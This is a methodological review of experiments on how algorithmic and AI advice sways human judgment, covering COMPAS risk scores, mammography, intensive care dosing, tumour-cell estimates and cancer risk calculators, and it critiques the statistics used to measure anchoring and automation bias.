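In the second experiment, new participants rated the same 40 defendants under the same payment terms. Vaccaro and Waldo subtracted 3 from every COMPAS score for one group and added 3 for the other, keeping all scores between 0 and 10. A defendant with a true score of 5 appeared as a 2 to one group and an 8 to the other. Ratings averaged 3.88 in the group that saw lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw raised scores, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

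Participants had little way to tell that the scores were false. On-screen text described COMPAS as software that uses machine learning to predict crime, and a one-paragraph profile gave them almost nothing to check a score against. The display also showed a risk level next to the number. A three-point shift presumably changed the risk level for many defendants, so the result is the combined effect of the number and the risk level.

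### Why the accuracy comparison missed the effect

Accuracy is a poor measure of a score's influence because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If seeing the score makes ten wrong predictions right and ten right predictions wrong, twenty answers have changed but accuracy is the same.

The true scores also had less room to move people's ratings. Vaccaro and Waldo suggest that crowdworkers and COMPAS judge defendants in much the same way, which would put the true score close to a participant's own rating. With a pull of 0.4, a true score one point from that rating moves it by only 0.4 points, which will rarely turn a "no" into a "yes". Most of the altered scores were three points from the true ones, and the researchers compared ratings, which show small changes that a yes-or-no prediction hides.

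Even with these explanations, it is puzzling that the true scores didn't clearly improve accuracy, because people who move a good part of the way towards a better predictor should become at least slightly more accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the effect, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a loss of about 7.5 percentage points to a gain of about 1, so the experiment was large enough to rule out a substantial improvement. Perhaps participants copied the score onto the rating scale without changing their minds about whether the defendant would reoffend. Vaccaro and Waldo's published results for the altered scores cover only ratings, so they can't exclude this.

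There is some evidence that the true scores changed predictions. *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (Vaccaro, 2019), the undergraduate thesis that describes the same experiments, reports that seeing COMPAS scores shifted people's predictions in favour of white defendants over black ones by some measures of fairness, including the balance of error rates. Some answers must therefore have changed, even though the total number of correct answers did not.

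The test of the warning has the same weakness. A warning could halve the scores' influence on participants' predictions without affecting accuracy, and Vaccaro and Waldo did not try the warning with altered scores. The warning may well have had no effect, since participants who explained how they had used the scores never mentioned it, but the experiment doesn't settle the question.

### Checking the published figures

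Vaccaro and Waldo say that ratings in the low-score group were 42.3% lower than in the high-score group. The averages were 3.88 and 5.96, so the difference is 2.08 points, or 35% of the high-score average. They presumably got 42.3% by dividing the difference by 4.92, the midpoint between the two averages.

They also report an average anchoring index of 56.71% across the 40 defendants. To check this, we need the gap between the displayed scores. The gap was 6 points for true scores between 3 and 7, but it narrowed near the ends of the scale. A true score of 9 was shown as 6 or 10, a gap of 4, and a true score of 10 was shown as 7 or 10, a gap of 3. Since 2.08 ÷ 6 is 35% and 2.08 ÷ 3 is 69%, we can tell from the overall averages only that the index lies between those two values.

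The true anchoring index for the COMPAS scores is uncertain, and may well be nearer 40% than the 56.71% that Vaccaro and Waldo report. The average ratings would give 56.71% only if the two scores displayed for each defendant were about 3.7 points apart on average. About a third of the defendants would then need true scores at the very end of the scale, and the rest would need scores close to an end, which is unlikely in a random sample. The average of 40 separate indices can be higher than the overall averages imply if ratings moved by a larger fraction for defendants whose two displayed scores were close together. But Vaccaro and Waldo also give an index of 67% for the experiment in which German lawyers threw dice, although sentences of five and eight months after throws of three and nine give an index of 50%.

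A 3-point error in a COMPAS score would add between 1 and 2 points to the error in people's ratings. The error bound also implies that ratings in the two groups were wrong by at least 1.04 points on average, whatever each defendant's correct score was.

Vaccaro and Waldo call the effect a cognitive bias. That is harder to defend, because their participants believed the scores were genuine output from COMPAS, which, unaltered, predicts better than they do. When two estimates are equally accurate, the benchmark is to give each a weight of 0.5, so moving between a third and two-thirds of the way towards the score could be sensible. The participants also had to guess how accurate COMPAS was. In the thesis, Vaccaro adds that they could only sometimes tell when the scores had influenced them, which suggests that they weren't choosing a weight deliberately. But people can give advice roughly the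 right weight without being aware of it.

### Bail predictions with genuine advice

Advice can have too little influence when researchers tell people how accurate it is. *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019) used 50 defendants from the same Florida data. The researchers trained a classifier that was correct for 68% of defendants, told participants its accuracy, and showed them its unaltered predictions. In the first study, 103 people predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, saw the classifier's yes-or-no prediction, and then answered again.

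Participants initially disagreed with the classifier on 1,458 of 5,150 predictions. After seeing its advice, they changed only 390 predictions, 340 towards the advice and 50 away from it, which reduced the disagreements by about a fifth. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

Participants would have been more accurate if they had followed the classifier more often. In a disagreement over a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right, so given the two accuracy rates and the number of disagreements, the classifier must have been right in about 64% of them. Someone who could not tell when the classifier was wrong should have sided with it every time. Participants had some ability to tell, because they departed from the advice more often when COMPAS put the defendant near the middle of its scale, where prediction is harder. But that ability was far too weak to justify ignoring the advice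 in four out of five disagreements.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also conclude that advice had more effect when it predicted that a defendant would not reoffend than when it predicted that he would. Their table of answers, however, suggests that predictions of a new crime were at least as persuasive per disagreement. Disagreements with the classifier fell from 1,149 to 939 (18%) when it predicted no new crime, and from 309 to 229 (26%) when it predicted one. Participants made more changes in the lenient direction because they had started out harsher than the classifier and so had more harsh predictions to change.

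A second study told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make them follow the classifier more, even when most of its early predictions were right. With 20 people in each group, however, only a large effect would have shown up. In a third study, people became more responsive to the advice when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions.

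These participants moved little while Vaccaro and Waldo's moved a lot, and the reason is unclear. They had already committed to an answer, they knew the classifier was wrong about a third of the time, and they saw a yes or no instead of a number, any of which could have weakened the anchoring effect. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, later directly tested the effect of the order of answer and advice.

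### Black and white defendants

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked whether a risk score has the same influence regardless of who the defendant is. They trained a model on American felony cases to predict whether a released defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. The 554 Mechanical Turk workers in the study each read 25 defendant profiles and estimated that risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers randomly assigned some workers to see the model's estimate and others to see only the profile.

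The scores were genuine, so the experiment compares seeing a score with seeing none, rather than a high score with a low one. Green and Chen measured the score's influence on predictions about each defendant with a weight of advice, using the average prediction of the group without the score as the first estimate and the average prediction of the group with the score as the final estimate. The weight averaged 0.61.

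Seeing the score also improved their predictions, unlike in Vaccaro and Waldo's first experiment. Green and Chen measured the accuracy of each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The average was 0.756 without the model, 0.786 with it, and 0.807 for the model alone. For a defendant who stays out of trouble, this measure rises when a prediction moves from 60% to 40%, and also when it moves from 40% to 30%, which a count of right and wrong answers would miss. As in the bail experiment, people with the score still predicted worse than the score alone, so they did not typically err by deferring to it too much.

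The racial difference appeared when the model's estimate was higher than people's own, and so less favorable to the defendant. The score's influence was then 0.68 for black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the model's estimate was lower, the influence was almost identical, at 0.61 for black defendants and 0.60 for white ones.

This would be a serious problem if it held in court, but the evidence for it is fragile. The p-value is 0.02 for one comparison among several, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.25. When the model's estimate was the higher one, it was only 11 percentage points higher on average, and dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences. In percentage points, the score raised predictions by 7.5 for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.076). It became significant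 when Green and Chen analysed each prediction separately, but each worker made 25 predictions, and these are weaker evidence than the same number of predictions from different workers.

Green and Chen also found that people went above the score for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Race itself had no significant effect on departures from the score once the analysis controlled for criminal history and similar facts. People raised their estimates for defendants with many previous arrests and convictions, which the model had already counted, and black defendants in the data had more of both. This double counting is a plausible way for a model that ignores race to widen a racial gap.

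Vaccaro's result on fairness could simply reflect errors in the COMPAS scores. COMPAS wrongly labels black defendants as future criminals at about twice the rate for white defendants, so people who gave every score the same weight would still reproduce some of that disparity. To test whether people respond to the scores differently by race, an experimenter could show them a black and a white defendant with the same record and the same altered score, and compare how far the score shifts their estimates for each.

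### From crowdworkers to judges

None of these participants was a judge. Vaccaro and Waldo expect judges to respond in the same way, and cite the experiment with estate agents. That experiment is weak evidence that expertise does not protect against anchoring, because listing prices are informative. The German sentencing experiments are more relevant, but they used a prosecutor's demand as the anchor, and a judge may have firmer views about a risk score she sees every day.

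Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited people who said they had served on juries. They preferred laypeople to judges because judges differ in their experience of risk tools, their usual cases and their attitudes to jail. Random assignment would balance such differences between two groups of judges, just as it does between two groups of crowdworkers. The differences may make the results noisier, but that is a better reason to recruit more judges than to study laypeople, especially since what judges have learned from past scores should affect how much weight they give the next one.

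### Wrong categories and percentages in breast imaging

False AI output can badly mislead specialists, even though clinicians can usually check it against the image, which a crowdworker reading about a defendant cannot do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grading of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a newly developed AI product had produced the suggestions, but no such product existed.

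The researchers made the first ten AI suggestions correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by readers' experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

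These falls are very large, but they compare a reader's performance on different mammograms, and some of the difference could come from harder images. The experiment also had no readings without AI, so we can't tell how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy and how much the right ones raised it.

It is also not clear that the radiologists trusted the system too much. It had just been right ten times in a row, and it was right on 70% of the 40 later mammograms. The published rates imply that inexperienced readers were right on about 62% of those and very experienced readers on about 71%, so the inexperienced readers would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, including the 12 false ones. Copying would still be a bad policy for a radiologist whose job is to catch the system's errors, and a product that misgraded 30% of mammograms should not be used in a clinic.

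In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, published in October 2026, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues changed the AI's risk estimate while keeping the case the same. They used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast cases, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Twenty radiology residents in Ankara read the cases as text, without images. Each case came with the line "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a percentage, which agreed with the radiologists' view in one version and contradicted it in the other. The two percentages differed by 33 to 80 percentage points (median 41). The researchers randomly gave each resident one of two forms, so that every case appeared with both percentages but no resident saw the same case twice.

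Residents chose the right management, such as a biopsy or annual screening, in 84.0% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 67.3% when it was false. Nearly all of the difference came from residents in their first three years.

| Readers | Measure | Correct AI output | False AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | BI-RADS category | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | BI-RADS category | 81.3% | 24.8% |
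| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | BI-RADS category | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: years 1–3 | Management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: years 4–5 | Management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For malignant cases, the junior residents' management accuracy fell from 92% to 48% when the displayed risk was falsely low. In a real clinic, a drop like this would mean missed cancers. Its exact size is uncertain because it represents 11 fewer correct answers out of 25, from ten people.

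When the displayed percentage was false, accuracy fell more for management, the choice between a biopsy and annual screening, than for the BI-RADS category. Among residents who got the category right despite a false estimate, 19.4% still chose the management that the estimate implied. This suggests that the display did more than distort how people used a response scale, which should have had little effect on management. But a sentence interpreting the risk accompanied the percentage and changed with it, and this sentence may have caused much of the effect.

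The senior residents apparently recognised most of the false estimates. The researchers asked everyone to rate their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The seniors' median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for false ones, while the juniors' medians were 4 and 3. Asking for that rating hints that some estimates may be wrong, and half of them were false. A resident who notices a system failing that often will stop relying on it, so the seniors might be more influenced by false estimates from a system that fails once in fifty cases.

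### Are less experienced readers more biased?

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret the juniors' errors as greater susceptibility to automation bias, but the juniors may have had good reason to rely more on the AI. Under the benchmark weight, people who make larger errors on their own should give the AI more weight, and will then make more mistakes when it is wrong. The junior residents were less skilled, putting only 44% of malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group even when the AI's estimate was correct. The researchers also counted every answer that matched the false suggestion as automation bias, including any that a resident would have given without seeing it.

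In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers rated 20 brain scans for suspected aneurysms, with and without AI marks, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among readers with intermediate experience and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

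On these scans, the least experienced readers had been as accurate as the most experienced ones but still deferred to the AI far more. That looks more like undue influence, or at least a lack of justified confidence in their own reading. Each group contributed only 30 ratings per condition, apparently from three people, so one unusually suggestible reader could account for much of the difference. The inexperienced readers may also have been less accurate on other scans, in which case a general policy of deferring to the AI would have made some sense.

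### Drug doses in a simulated intensive care ward

The clinical experiments described so far all used cases with agreed answers. The right dose of fluid or blood-pressure drugs for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is often unknown, so sepsis dosing is well suited to an altered-number test. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues found with written cases that AI advice shifted doctors' doses. The same group then moved the experiment into a mock intensive care ward, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher acting as the nurse.

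In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive care doctors. Each doctor assessed six patients and prescribed hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation on a screen and prescribed again. The researchers had invented all the recommendations. Four were safe and two were unsafe (extreme overdoses or underdoses), and the recommendation for the same patient varied between doctors.

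The doctors were told beforehand that the system had performed well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it on current patients. They learned only at the end that the recommendations were fictitious. But unlike the crowdworkers who saw altered COMPAS scores, they had the knowledge to recognise an extreme dose. Colleagues who tried the cases in advance agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

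Doctors were asked whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's recommended dose automatically. They said yes for 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones. The study's abstract reports 92% for unsafe recommendations, which includes doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The 29% does not appear to include them, so 83% is the fairer comparison. Requests for a senior opinion rose from 40% before the recommendation to 57% after an unsafe one.

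The doctors were willing to stop 29% of the safe doses, probably because they disagree so much about treatment. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed 19 of the same doctors and found that their first fluid prescriptions differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 ml an hour. The AI shifted fluid prescriptions by much less, about 80 ml an hour after a safe recommendation and 40 ml after an unsafe one.

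The eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked at the AI screen more when the recommended dose was unsafe, but they did not spend significantly more time on its explanations or look back significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They may have remembered enough to reject the dose. The explanations were the same for safe and unsafe doses, which Nagendran and colleagues list as a limitation because a real system would explain a different dose differently. For an altered-number test, this is an advantage because only the doses changed.

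An implausible number should get less weight than a plausible one, as in the earlier example of a possible malfunction. The doctors' noradrenaline prescriptions don't clearly follow that rule, since they moved by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation but by only 0.01 after a safe one. Festor and colleagues also found no significant difference in weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations.

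Among the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking analysis, final noradrenaline doses differed from the AI's dose by an average of 0.30 units in unsafe cases and 0.04 in safe ones. If the average shifts of 0.08 and 0.01 units were all towards the AI's dose, doctors closed about a fifth of the gap in both cases (0.08 ÷ 0.38 and 0.01 ÷ 0.05). This estimate is rough because the shifts come from all 38 doctors and the published figures are heavily rounded.

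The average weight of close to a fifth could reflect anchoring, with doctors rejecting a dangerous dose but still drifting towards it. It could also arise if doctors adopted the AI's dose in the roughly one-sixth of unsafe cases where they did not stop the AI, and ignored it in all the others. The researchers' plots partly support the second explanation, since the doctors whom unsafe doses influenced most tended to be those who asked for senior help. A hospital would need different remedies for the two patterns. Supervision could catch a few doctors who accept a dangerous dose, but a supervisor would find it much harder to notice a small shift in everyone's prescriptions.

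## Experiments that compare clinicians' estimates with and without AI

Researchers invented the doses shown to the intensive care doctors and the false BI-RADS categories shown to the radiologists. In other experiments, researchers show clinicians the real output of a working system and infer anchoring from how far the clinicians' estimates move. These experiments are closer to ordinary use because the system makes real mistakes at its usual rate. But the researchers don't assign the AI's number at random, so it can rise and fall with the clinicians' estimates even if the clinicians ignore it, as it can in ordinary hospital records.

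### Tumour cell percentages read twice

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this percentage to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Pathologists usually judge it by eye, and they often disagree.

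Each participant first read 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they read the same images again, and the screen also showed an AI's estimate, the cells it had detected, and example images meant to explain its reasoning. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The AI was a real cell detector, trained on only one of the three image collections in the study. It was very accurate on about half of the images and greatly overestimated or underestimated on the rest.

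The average error fell from 14.4 percentage points without the AI to 12.0 with it. To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression that predicted each second estimate from the same person's first estimate and the AI's number. The weights were 0.55 on the first estimate and 0.44 on the AI's number, which they interpret as a moderate anchoring effect. The weight on the AI's number was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

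They also counted reversals across a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 560 readings with AI, participants switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. In 38 of these cases they changed a correct answer to a wrong one, and in the other 29 they corrected a wrong answer. The 38 harmful reversals, about 7% of the 560 readings, are the study's measure of automation bias. The countdown did not make them more common (19 with it and 19 without), but their average error was larger with the countdown (27.8 points) than without it (19.4).

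Harmful reversals can outnumber helpful ones even while the average error falls, because only changes that cross the threshold are counted, regardless of their size. If the true value is 40%, moving from 70% to 45% is a large improvement, but it is not counted if both estimates are on the same side of the threshold. A move from 27% to 24% when the true value is 26% counts as a harmful reversal, although the error grows by only one percentage point.

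### What an unaided second reading would show

The regression weight of 0.44 doesn't establish that the AI influenced anyone. Even if the participants had never seen the AI's number in the second round, their second estimates would have correlated with it, because both track the true percentage. The regression would still give weight to the AI's number, because that number contains information about the true percentage that the first estimate lacks.

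A worked example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the true values *T* have a spread of 20 points. A reader's first estimate *I* and second estimate *F* each equal *T* plus an error with a spread of 15, and the AI's number *A* equals *T* plus an error with a spread of 10. All the errors are unrelated, and the reader ignores the AI. The variance of *I* is then 400 + 225 = 625, and the variance of *A* is 400 + 100 = 500. Any two of the three numbers have only the truth in common, so each pair has a covariance of 400. The regression weights *b*<sub>I</sub> and *b*<sub>A</sub> solve these equations:

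625*b*<sub>I</sub> + 400*b*<sub>A</sub> = 400

400*b*<sub>I</sub> + 500*b*<sub>A</sub> = 400

The solution is *b*<sub>I</sub> = 0.26 and *b*<sub>A</sub> = 0.59, which would make people who never saw the AI's number appear to rely on it more than on their own first estimate.

Real readers repeat some of their mistakes. For example, a pathologist who judges tumour cells by area instead of number will tend to overestimate the same images both times. If the errors in the two readings have a correlation of 0.6, the covariance between *I* and *F* rises to 535, and the weights become 0.70 and 0.24.

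| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's number |
|---|---|---|
| Reader ignores AI, unrelated errors | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Reader ignores AI, errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| The 28 participants | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The participants probably used the AI, since their average error fell by more than two points. Some of that improvement could be due to practice, because the round with AI always came second. The regression alone can't show how much they used the AI.

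The effect of the countdown has a similar problem. Without AI, the average error was 15.3 points with the countdown and 13.6 without it. A hurried first estimate is a less reliable guide to the truth, so the regression gives more weight to the AI's number. In the example, a similar increase in human error (from 15 to 17) raises the AI's weight from 0.59 to 0.63 if the two readings have unrelated errors. If they share errors as in the table's second row, and haste adds fresh error to each reading, the weight rises from 0.24 to 0.33. The observed rise from 0.41 to 0.48 is no larger than the rise in this second case. Hurried readers would also have good reason to rely more on the AI, since the benchmark weight increases with their own error.

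### A reliance score that counts noise

Rosbach and colleagues also used a normalised version of weight of advice:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| ÷ (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

Unlike weight of advice, this score always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI's number is 60%, and her second estimate is 30%. Her weight of advice is −0.5, because she moved away from the AI's number. Her reliance score is 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25, the same as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards it.

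Ordinary variation between readings therefore produces a positive score. If the errors in both human readings and the AI's number are unrelated and of the same kind and size, the second reading is on average as far from the first reading as from the AI's number, and by symmetry people who ignore the AI have a mean reliance of exactly 0.5. The participants' mean was 0.51. With the more accurate AI in the example, the mean for people who ignore it is about 0.53 if errors are unrelated and about 0.45 if they are correlated at 0.6.

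The countdown raised the participants' mean reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. In the example, hurried readers who ignore the AI would raise it by only 0.01 to 0.03, so this result is somewhat better evidence than the regression was that haste increased real reliance on the AI. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, is less informative. It gives a mean reliance of 0.62 for the harmful reversals, but a reversal is by definition a case where the reader moved to the AI's side of the threshold, so a high score is almost guaranteed.

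The findings on experience and confidence also depend on this score. Reliance was 0.06 lower for each step up across four experience bands, so people with more than 15 years' experience scored about 0.18 lower than those with less than five. Reliance was also 0.03 lower for each extra point of confidence in the unaided reading, on a five-point scale, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. It was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the aided reading.

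Rosbach and colleagues conclude that experience and self-assurance reduce dependence on the AI. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, similarly reports that experts and more self-confident users were less likely to follow wrong advice. But experienced pathologists may give more consistent readings, which lowers the reliance score whether or not they look at the AI. Only two participants had less than five years' experience. For aided confidence, causation could also run the other way, since people may feel confident because the AI agrees with them.

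Some reversals across the threshold are also noise. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI's answer, and 46 of their 1,300 diagnoses changed from right to wrong. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician's first answer had matched the AI's, so the clinician had moved away from the AI. Rosbach and colleagues published their participants' data for the tumour images, so anyone could count how often participants crossed the threshold away from the AI's side and compare that with the 67 reversals towards the AI.

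### Helpful and harmful advice

Rosbach and colleagues checked whether the weight participants gave the AI's number depended on its quality. The weight was 0.74 in the 297 readings where the AI's number was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 in the 234 readings where it was further from the truth. They conclude that anchoring was weaker, but still present, when the advice was poor.

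The check shows that the association isn't limited to readings where the AI was more accurate than the first estimate. It doesn't show that the AI caused the association, because the readings were divided partly by how wrong the first estimate was. When the AI is closer to the truth, the first estimate is often unusually bad, so a fresh reading tends to be better and so closer to the AI's number. In the example with unrelated errors, people who never saw the AI would still produce AI weights of 0.77 for helpful advice and 0.19 for harmful advice.

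A control group that read the images twice without AI would settle whether the AI moved the estimates. Random assignment would make the two groups comparable, and the control group's regression would show how much weight the AI's number gets when nobody has seen it. If *b*<sub>0</sub> is that weight and *b* is the weight in the group with AI, the real influence *w* is:

*w* = (*b* − *b*<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 − *b*<sub>0</sub>)

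This assumes that people who see the AI's number average it with the fresh estimate they would otherwise have given. If the control group repeated its first estimates exactly, *b*<sub>0</sub> would be 0 and the real influence would equal the reported weight of 0.44. With the errors in the table's second row, *b*<sub>0</sub> is 0.24 and the real influence is 0.26. If the errors in the two readings correlated at only 0.3, *b*<sub>0</sub> would be 0.41 and the real influence about 0.05.

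Experimenters with too few specialists could instead hide the AI's number on a random selection of images in the second round. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used a similar design with 228 doctors. Each doctor chose treatments for four to six complex cases and saw no AI advice on one of them, chosen at random. Without the advice, doctors made the best choice 47.1% of the time, which gives a baseline for measuring the advice's effect.

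Even a control group would not show whether the pathologists relied on the AI too much. In the quality check, the AI was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate in 56% of readings. If the human and AI errors were normally distributed and unrelated, this would imply a benchmark weight of about 0.59 for the AI, so an influence of 0.44 would be too small. But the AI's errors were probably not normally distributed, because it was very accurate on some images and far off on others, and a few very large errors could bring the benchmark below 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that their participants adjusted towards the AI by more than the 30% typical for advice, but typical behaviour is a poor standard for how much weight this AI deserved.

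### Cancer risk estimates by general practitioners

Asking for the second estimate right after the first removes most of the noise that a two-week gap introduces. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave 157 British general practitioners (GPs) descriptions of 20 fictional patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The GPs estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have the disease. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a risk calculator available in British GPs' software, and typed a final estimate while their first was still visible.

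The GPs' first estimates differed from the algorithm's by 16.5 percentage points on average, and their final estimates by 6.4. The mean weight of advice was 0.54. Only 9 of the 3,140 responses moved away from the algorithm, whereas in the worked example about a third of unaided second readings would move away. The GPs were therefore almost certainly responding to the algorithm's number. Counting such responses for the tumour images would be a quick way to test whether those participants were following the AI.

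Few individual answers were close to the average weight of 0.54. Where the GP and the algorithm initially disagreed, the GP kept the first estimate in 29% of cases and adopted the algorithm's in 27%. Only 12% of the final estimates had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Doctors kept their first answer more often in the simulated intensive care ward, where Festor and colleagues found that they changed their prescriptions in only 46% of trials.

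Pálfi and colleagues argue that the best weight was probably close to 1, so the GPs used the algorithm too little. They have a good case for these patients, because the descriptions contained almost nothing that QCancer does not use, which left the GPs little to add, and the algorithm's developers had derived it from the records of 2.5 million patients. In a real consultation, a GP can see how ill the patient looks and may remember earlier visits, which would lower the best weight. The patients were also fictional, so nobody can check either estimate against an outcome.

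The GPs discounted numbers far from their own only slightly more than close ones. When the algorithm's number was close to a GP's first estimate, each extra point of distance moved the estimate another 0.78 points towards it. At a distance of 50 points, each extra point still moved the estimate about 0.58 points. The GPs had reason to think that a cancer calculator was working properly and that their own estimates were rough, whereas someone who suspected a malfunction would discount a distant number much more. GPs who gave wider ranges around their first estimates moved further, although the analysis did not separate the effect of range width from that of initial distance from the algorithm's number.

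Half of the GPs also read an explanation of how the algorithm worked, including that it distinguished cancer patients from others about 90% of the time. The explanation had no clear effect on how far they changed their estimates (the difference was 0.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.9). This may be only weak evidence that the GPs weren't weighing the number by its accuracy, because most of them already had a favourable view of such algorithms, and a 90% success rate at telling patients apart doesn't measure how far a typical risk estimate is from the truth.

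*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* gives better evidence that clinicians respond to a number's source. 283 palliative care clinicians estimated patients' chances of surviving two weeks, before and after seeing a prognostic model's output. Half believed that the advice came from another clinician. The weight of advice was 0.12 lower in that group, although the numbers were the same. A pure anchoring effect, in which only the number matters, can't explain this difference. No group saw a number it knew was random, so the trial can't show how much of the remaining shift toward the advice was anchoring.

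The algorithm changed the GPs' decisions much less than their estimates. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, report that the same GPs changed their inclination to refer a patient to a specialist 26% of the time, and reversed the decision only 3% of the time. One reason may be the low official referral threshold, which *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, a follow-up with GPs, gives as a 3% risk of cancer. A doctor who lowers an estimate from 30% to 12% should still refer the patient. The algorithm may also have changed the number GPs wrote down more than it changed their view of the patient, as it would if anchoring distorted their use of the response scale.

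Pálfi and colleagues expect that GPs would end up closer to the algorithm's estimate if they didn't first commit to their own. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of AI-first and AI-second diagnosis, also raises this question of timing.

### Radiologists who underweight AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them more information about the patient did. They attribute the lack of improvement to two mistakes by the radiologists, who gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

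Correlated errors raise the weight that a more accurate AI deserves, as in the earlier benchmark table, so a radiologist who assumes that her errors and the AI's are independent will give such an AI too little weight. The same assumption leads her to give a less accurate AI too much weight. For example, if the AI has an error spread of 15 points and she has one of 10, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the correct weight on the AI from 0.31 to 0.14. Both mistakes can occur in the same hospital if its AI systems differ in quality.

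The conclusion that radiologists underweight the AI depends on a model of how people update their beliefs. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes the model in a 2023 paper by Agarwal and colleagues as a modified form of Bayes' rule. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies her prior odds by a factor that reflects the strength of the new evidence. The modified rule raises the prior odds and the factor each to a power, and a power below 1 on the factor means she underreacts to the evidence. Suppose a radiologist thinks the chance of disease is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 6, bringing her estimate to 60%. If she raises the 6 to the power of 0.5, she arrives at only 38%.

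Kovach and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 377 Americans who judged from photographs whether people were over 21, before and after an AI recommendation. Participants who were nearly certain made the largest changes when the AI contradicted them, although the rule predicts fairly small changes for such people. Two other rules predicted the pooled answers better. The result doesn't overturn the finding about radiologists, because these participants were laypeople who saw a verbal recommendation ("More likely Over 21") instead of a probability. But it suggests that the estimated size of the radiologists' underreaction could change with the model used to estimate it.

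### First readings of the heart's ejection fraction

In some clinical work, the specialist never makes an unaided estimate. The ejection fraction is the percentage of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. To measure it, a sonographer traces the ventricle on an ultrasound video, and a cardiologist then checks and adjusts the tracing. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 3,495 stored ultrasound examinations to receive an initial tracing from either an AI or a sonographer.

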